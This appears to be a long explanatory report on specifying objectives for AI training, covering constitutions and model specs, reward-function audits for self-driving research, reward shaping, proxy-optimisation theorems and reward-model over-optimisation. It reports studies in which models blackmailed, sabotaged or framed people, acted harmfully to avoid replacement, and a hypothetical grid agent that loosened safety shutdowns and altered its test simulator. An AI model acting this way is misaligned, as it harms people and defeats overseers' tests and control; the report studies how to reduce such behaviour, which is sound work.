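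Errors that repeat don't cancel in this way. If a verifier credits every answer that contains "780", the model is rewarded for writing "780". Zhu and Kang tested one kind of repeated error by training a mathematics model on wrong answer keys. Some earlier experiments had suggested that even this does little harm, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data were right. With those removed, the model scored 8 to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the score fell by only 1.5%, so a small number of repeated errors may also be tolerable. The errors people had made in the database queries did more harm, lowering accuracy by 5 to 12%.

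### Values written as prose

A rubric describes a good answer to one question. Some companies also publish general descriptions of how their models should behave. *Claude's new constitution*, from Anthropic, describes the values and character the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. The company also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

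Prose can express reasons, exceptions and uncertainty that a short list of weights can't. An algorithm can't maximise prose directly, so one way to use it in training is to have a language model read it and judge possible responses. Anthropic, for example, has Claude use the constitution to rank responses. Training on these judgments again means optimising a number.

The judge then has to settle trade-offs that the text leaves open. Suppose someone asks how to stop taking a prescribed drug without seeing a doctor. One response explains how, which serves human agency, and another urges them to see a doctor, which serves harm minimisation. If the judge gives the first response 7 and the second 6, those scores settle how much each value counts in that case. This is more flexible than a fixed weight, since the judge can weigh the values differently for a more dangerous drug. It is also harder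 to inspect, because nobody wrote the trade-off down.

A judge can also approve a response without checking why it is good. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into this problem at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal, and it did so 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar cases, using a judge to remove every response that took the harmful option. The rate fell only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, which they attribute to that model being inaccurate on such cases.

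The rate fell much further when the training responses discussed the ethical reasons for refusing:

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, harmful responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar cases, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

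In the table's advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Training on this data still matched the result from the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response in the data to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

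### Teaching the text directly

Developers can also train a model on the text itself, or on documents that discuss it. Training still maximises a number, but the number is now the probability the model gives to each next word, so nobody has to score the model's behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues did this with documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

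One reason this might work is that examples rarely show which principle lies behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations fitted both principles, the documents determined which one each copy learned.

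Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, self-preservation. They wrote a specification that explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained two open-weight models on documents about the specification, then on ordinary conversations that demonstrated the intended behaviour. In the tests, each model worked as a company's email agent, encountered information that it might be replaced, and could do something harmful to prevent this. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on the documents or the conversations alone did not come close to these results.

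They also compared explanations with extra rules. One version of the specification had five bare rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third instead added many more specific rules, matching the reasons in length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the reasons were better at stopping models from reinterpreting a rule to justify causing harm. One model did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons. This gives some support to OpenAI's plan to explore training that teaches models why its principles matter.

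These results are good evidence that written principles can affect behaviour in situations that look very different from the training examples. They are weaker evidence that the effect carries over to unrelated values, because Li and colleagues wrote their specification about self-preservation and then tested for self-preservation. Training on examples alone may also work about as well if there are enough of them. In one of the two models, it did almost as well as training that included the documents when the team used up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning.

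## Testing an objective before it is used

A designer can easily test a candidate objective by calculating how it scores outcomes that people can already rank. Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks for reward functions, most of which need no training, and tried them on published research about self-driving cars. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

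| What to look for | How to test it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewards for habits | Ask whether each term measures an outcome or a way of getting there | Remove the habit, or add it separately in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged |
| 2. Wrong rankings | Score two courses of events that nearly everyone ranks the same way | Change the reward until it gives the same ranking |
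| 3. Wrong level of risk | Find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally | Adjust the penalties to match a risk that people accept |
| 4. Loopholes | Take bad behaviour from a trained system, edit out the bad part and score both versions | Remove whatever makes the bad version score higher |
| 5. Missing outcomes | List what people care about in the task and look for each item in the formula | Add the missing items |
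| 6. Double counting | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Tuning by trial and error | Ask whether the designer adjusted the reward because training went badly | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better, or to tune separate hints |
| 8. Incomplete description | Write down the reward, discount factor, length of a time step and conditions that end the task | Fill in what is missing and give reasons |

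Double counting is hard to fix when two penalties overlap only partly. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both count damage to the taxi, but the first also covers injuries and the second also covers ordinary wear, so the designer can't drop either one without losing something. It is better to split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and damage to the taxi, and remove only the last part.

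### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

The second check often takes only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues reproduce a reward function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019. Every tenth of a second, it awards up to 5 points for speed and subtracts 0.1 for the time taken, and it subtracts 10 for a collision. A car that drives straight ahead at the best speed for 20 seconds and then crashes gets about 970 points, while a car that stays parked for the same time gets −20.

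Comparing outcomes can also reveal less obvious faults. Suppose a taxi service's reward is the share of each route it completes. One service always drops its riders off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average half a route and so score the same, but Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

The third check adds risk. Earlier, a rider's answer about gambles gave the utility of a parked taxi. Here the designer works backwards from the reward function to the gamble it implies. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10. If p is the chance of arriving, driving and staying parked score equally when

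$$-5 = 10p - 10(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.25$$

This objective therefore accepts three crashes for every successful trip. To compare it with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)\times \text{trip length}$$

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that each crash happens halfway through a trip. If trips are 1 km long, the result is 0.83 km per crash.

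The taxi reward at the start of this report does badly on the same test. Arriving returned 80, staying parked 0 and crashing −1,010, so driving breaks even with staying parked at 12.6 successful trips per crash. If each trip covers 10 km, that is a crash every 131 km. Raising the crash penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 points increases the distance only to about 1,260 km. A designer who wants a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of about 8 million points.

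Knox and colleagues also suggest setting such weights by pricing every outcome. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. At that price, a trip with a net benefit of $20 is worth taking only if the risk of killing someone is below 1 in 580,000.

### The driving audit of 2021

In a study first posted in 2021, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of them in detail, filling in missing information by writing to the researchers.

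Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving but sometimes conflict with it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Nine of the ten reward functions gave enough information to calculate returns. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but allowed far too much risk. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk 16–17-year-old driver in the United States.

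That strictest function, from a 2019 paper by Cai, Luo and colleagues, subtracts at least 500 points for a collision. This penalty is less severe than it sounds, because a car that stays parked loses 120 points by the two-minute time limit. Trips are only about 40 metres long, so even a hundred successful trips per crash would mean a crash every 4 km.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine systems was for a racing game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it. Still, a 2,000-fold gap would remain large even if the estimates were off by a wide margin. The audit covered published research, so we can't use it to judge the systems companies were running on public roads.

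One defence of small crash penalties is that they help a system learn. If each crash loses millions of points, a system that drives badly may learn that it scores best by staying parked, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can keep the full penalty in the true reward but train with a smaller one at first, raising it as the driving improves. Starting from a policy that can already drive would also help.

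### Giving hints without changing the goal

Designers reward habits partly because a taxi that earns points only on arrival may wander for a long time before it earns any. Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide the system while it learns. The obvious choice is to give the taxi a point for every kilometre it moves closer to the destination, but if it loses no points for moving away, it can drive round a block and collect the bonus on every lap. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave a bonus of this kind to 20 simulated agents that had to cross a small grid, and none of them learned the task.

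The 1999 method of rewarding changes in value, by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance still to go. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trip of three steps, the discounted extras add up to

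$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens on a longer trip, so after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every state that ends the task has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends only on where the taxi started, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and the best policies are still the best. For a task that never ends, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

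The potential must be 0 at the end of a trip. Suppose there is no discounting and the designer uses minus the distance everywhere, including where a trip ends early. A crash 1 km from the destination would then earn 8 points more than a safe stop 9 km from it.

The theorem applies to the best policies, not to the system's behavior during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also used a grid with a strip of lava, where the potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Halfway across, stepping into the lava raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and immediately earned 0.5 points, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. The total shaping reward for an episode was the same whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best policy. But shaping by straight-line distance more than doubled deaths early in training.

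Shaping may not speed up learning much either. In the lava task, shaping based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, though shaping based on the length of the shortest route around the obstacles did. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but was less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the size of the extra rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed throughout training.

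Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning with a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial value estimates. The designer can therefore sometimes leave the reward unchanged and put the hint in those estimates, which experience can then correct.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had trained a system, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and trained again until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92% of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. In August 2026, Shi and Knox still called the practice common. These later reports cover reinforcement learning in general, so they don't show whether driving rewards have improved since the audit.

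Booth and colleagues tested what this practice does to a reward function. In their simulated world, food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each of 200 steps. The true objective is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

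In one experiment, researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores on the true objective. Changing the algorithm's settings almost completely reshuffled the ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. It was 0.11 between the rankings at two learning rates, which control how much each experience changes the agent's estimates. With one reward function, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

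Changing the discount factor changes the objective itself, so we would expect it to affect which rewards work. The result for the learning rate, which isn't part of the objective, is better evidence that a designer can overfit a reward by tuning it to one algorithm's quirks. Some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance, since each score averaged only ten training runs.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the same task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the right policy the best one. Only 47% did so for every placement of food and water, so the rest failed to express the task. Nearly everyone (97%) added hints to the reward, even though the algorithms could learn from the true objective alone.

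Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy case, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. To count as better, a reward had to produce 20,000 more steps without hunger over a million steps of training. That margin is fairly small, so the percentage might be lower under a stricter definition.

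The main cause of invalid rewards was that people scored each situation separately. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The algorithm adds up rewards over time, so numbers that look reasonable individually can produce a bad policy. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 points on most steps, while one that walks to the food risks getting thirsty on the way and losing a point per step. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

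Language models can now do this tuning. Typically a model writes several reward functions as code, trains a system on each, and revises the most successful. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots. In one round of a button-pressing task, robots trained on eight candidate functions had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. One method, CARD, uses the second check to save training time. It tests whether each candidate gives earlier successes higher scores than earlier failures.

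Even when selection is automated, the score used to pick the winner needs testing. Of 67 trained policies for a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote scripts that scored about as well by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The only raters were two of the researchers, but few people would call these results good.

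### Testing reward models and rubrics

A designer can't read a neural network term by term, as they can a driving reward. Knox and colleagues say there is no apparent way to fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective, but that their checks can partly evaluate it.

For a reward model, the equivalent of the second check is to hold back some human comparisons during training and see how often the model agrees with them. The average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 20 of 1,000 held-out comparisons depend on a drug dose. A model that gets 95% of the others right but only five of those 20 still scores 93.6% overall. Dangerous categories therefore need separate scores, and usually more examples.

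Held-out comparisons also contain the raters' mistakes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function matches a person's preferences, and warns that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. If raters favour long answers, a model that has learned the same bias will match their judgments very closely.

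Pairs of answers that differ in only one respect can expose such a bias. Repeating a paragraph shouldn't raise the score, and replacing a safe dose with a dangerous one should lower it a lot. The designer can then compare the sizes of the two effects, as in the risk check. If each repeated paragraph adds 0.4 points and the dangerous dose subtracts 1, an answer with the dangerous dose and three repeated paragraphs would outscore the short, safe one. The effects may not add up so neatly, so the designer should also score both answers and compare them directly.

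The same checks reveal faults in the bicarbonate rubric. It ranks the full dose above the safe one. It also gives points for applying the formula and again for using the patient's weight and blood values, which the formula already requires, so a single calculation earns 8 of the 22 points.

A designer can look for qualities that a rubric leaves out by asking judges who haven't seen the rubric to compare answers, as the Scale AI team did. The judges must also be able to see what matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people watched videos of robots and rated whether the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with benchmark scores for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for helping patients, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show.

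### Faults the checks can miss

A reward function that gives every crash the same penalty can meet the required distance per crash even though it penalizes scraping a bollard as much as injuring a child. The second check would reveal this only if someone thought to compare those two outcomes.

Designers also test a reward in the situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reward chosen to work in those situations may cause bad behaviour in others, such as on an unfamiliar type of terrain. The paper proposes that the system treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and avoid risks where that evidence is unclear.

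Running more random tests helps only up to a point, because they are likely to miss rare flaws. An objective that gives the wrong result in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, but one that is wrong in 1 situation in 100,000 has about a 99.7% chance. Searching for cases likely to expose flaws is more efficient. In simulations, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found flaws faster by choosing environments for what they might reveal about the reward than by choosing them at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment was a road with only two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash.

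The checks also work best where people agree. Nearly everyone ranks staying parked above crashing, but people disagree about how much a taxi should slow down to avoid startling pedestrians. One company could set the penalty for startling someone at ten times another company's, and both reward functions could pass all eight checks.

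## What happens when a simplified objective is optimised strongly

An objective can pass every test and still score untested outcomes wrongly. A weak optimiser may never reach those outcomes, but a stronger one compares more options, so it is more likely to find one whose high score is an error. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual version, that a measure stops working well once people adopt it as a target.

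The law is only a rule of thumb, and many measures keep working after they become targets. Several theorems describe more precisely when optimising a proxy does harm, and each depends heavily on one or two of its assumptions.

### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, and the proxy objective includes only some of the attributes. In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the company's proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Optimising this proxy raises total utility at first and then lowers it. The same happens when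 the proxy covers any other pair of attributes.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before, so the best state is balanced, with x and y both at 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with both at 3, and the proxy is x alone.

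| Stage | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent has used the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Proxy at its maximum, if y can't go below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Proxy at its maximum, if y can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The last step gains 0.07 units of happiness and loses ten units of beauty, but the proxy includes only happiness. The same happens to every attribute the proxy omits, because as long as the attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes.

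Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem applies when, for any given level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this situation. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result depends on that last condition. If y can't go below 0 and the world starts with both attributes at 2, maximising x raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can do harm under those functions too.

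Neth proposes a condition that is easier to check against a real case. Suppose an omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. The world that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. To apply the condition, a designer has to judge whether losing all of the omitted attribute would outweigh any possible gain in the proxy.

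### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth points out that a proxy can be simple without omitting any values. A designer who doesn't know how much two values matter might add them with equal weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover this case.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, 2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy leads to a Pareto-optimal state, but they prove that every Pareto-optimal state can result from optimising some proxy of this kind. In Neth's example, optimising the proxy 20x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, leaves beauty at 0 even though the proxy counts both.

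The harm therefore depends on how bad the worst Pareto-optimal state is. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, where the two attributes are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At one extreme, the agent serves as many meals as possible, all of them dreadful. This state is Pareto optimal because no change could improve satisfaction without reducing the number of meals.

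### Why reward functions nearly always conflict somewhere

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward function "hackable" if changing the policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

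Randomness changes this. Suppose the robot cleans the attic on a randomly chosen half of days and does nothing on the rest. This policy averages 0.5 on both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all stochastic policies, two Markov reward functions never conflict only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is linear:

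$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. Because action probabilities can vary smoothly, the points fill a solid region, and small moves in any direction are possible from inside it. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small move raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. This is still true among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, since they fill a solid region too.

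A finite list of policies has gaps between the policies, so any true reward has a useful proxy that never conflicts with it on that list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the visit counts of the listed policies do not all lie on one line.

The theorem applies so broadly because it uses a strict definition of hackability. If the true reward function subtracts 3 points for a hard brake and the proxy subtracts 3.001, the two functions are hackable, even though no rider would notice the difference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that are unrelated to the true one. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

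### One wrong number

Cross and colleagues also study a world with finitely many states, each with a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit is certain to leave people with the lowest value in that world.

In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

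| Setting | People's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four settings correctly, but one error leads it to rate the crash highest. The chance of a crash depends on how strongly it optimises. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose each setting at first, then multiplies the odds of each by e^(k × value), where k is its optimising power. The chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50.

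If people value no state at exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β allows a single error, because the proxy can then score the wrong state above all the others. If people gave 1.0 to letting both trains go straight, the crash could only tie with it, and the agent might choose either. A catastrophic proxy would then have to misvalue that setting as well. In general, when people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must misvalue every state that people value at 1, plus one other state.

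A designer can easily check four settings, but 30 switches have over a billion, and tests for loopholes can cover only a few of them. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, catastrophic proxies exist no matter how closely training makes the proxy match people's values, as long as it allows some error somewhere. They prove this by adding a very narrow spike to the proxy at the state people like least.

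### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues study objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. They assume the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They ask how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain for that policy to be safe.

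They start from the observation that incompetence is usually harmless. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V† between the value of these two outcomes and count anything below it as catastrophic. Their first theorem is

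$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best objective chosen without knowledge of people's preferences. Bern(v) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability v, and p is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over environments.

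In the simplest case, safe outcomes are worth 1, unsafe outcomes are worth 0, and σ̄ drops out. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the threshold is 0.5. The KL term is then about 9 bits, roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome half the time. But the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify safe ones for every situation. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the requirement grows to 9 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion comparisons.

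Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs software for a power grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulated tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by changing the simulator. A designer can fix either fault after seeing it, but can't list all such faults beforehand.

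The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. But people's preferences about similar outcomes are related, and someone who objects to one fatal blackout objects to all of them. A second theorem allows clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits stays large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow clusters but less so for broad ones, such as every outcome where the power stays on and nobody gets hurt. A capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in that cluster, so p would be close to 1, and the minimum in the example would fall from 9 billion bits to about 9. Nine bits might still not be enough, but the theorem would no longer be a reason for alarm.

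Their final theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It shows that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy combined with a suitable limit on optimisation does better than the harmless starting point. The only condition is that some harmless policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right limit.

### Is training likely to produce a bad proxy?

Most of these theorems prove that a bad proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural and that they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the match is close. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on how one measures simplicity.

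In the railway example, suppose exactly one of the four values is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the agent's number for it is random between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the crash only if the crash's value is the wrong one and the random number exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1 in 40.

Errors become more dangerous as the number of options grows, even if the error rate stays the same. If an agent has 1,000 settings whose correct values never exceed 0.9, and 1% of those values are replaced by random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one of the ten errors scores above 0.9 is 65%. With 10,000 settings and 100 errors, it is over 99.99%. A strong optimiser will then almost certainly choose a setting because of an error, but the setting will be roughly random and not necessarily the worst. On a railway, such a choice might cause a delay. Marklund and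 colleagues expect much worse from a superintelligent agent because they think nearly all the outcomes it could bring about are bad.

Real proxies also differ from these random ones. A reward model usually gives similar scores to similar answers, so it has fewer isolated spikes, but its errors can affect whole groups of answers at once. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care. They also cite an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The usual training method can also make a bad proxy likely, as Marklund and colleagues proved in the case of the taxi that drove around empty forever.

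Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest measuring the likelihood. A designer who has several proxies for what people want trains the system on some of them and tests it on the rest. For example, a company could train a chatbot on ratings of accuracy and clarity, then check whether its safety ratings also improve. Good results would be evidence that the system learned something the proxies have in common. However, the test would miss any kind of failure that none of the held-out proxies can detect.

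### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

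One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. This moves the chatbot away from its starting behaviour by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

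For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.2. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 at about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 at 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A chatbot five times as large didn't over-optimise more, which is some evidence against the worry that more capable systems always exploit a proxy further. But a fivefold difference is small, and these chatbots only wrote single answers.

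Random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 3 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward 1.5 points above average. A higher proxy score therefore still means a better answer on average. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be larger or more systematic among the answers that score highest on the proxy.

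Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons between answers. The formula used for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answers. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

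Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available, a fraction p of answers is relevant to any one prompt, and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

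$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

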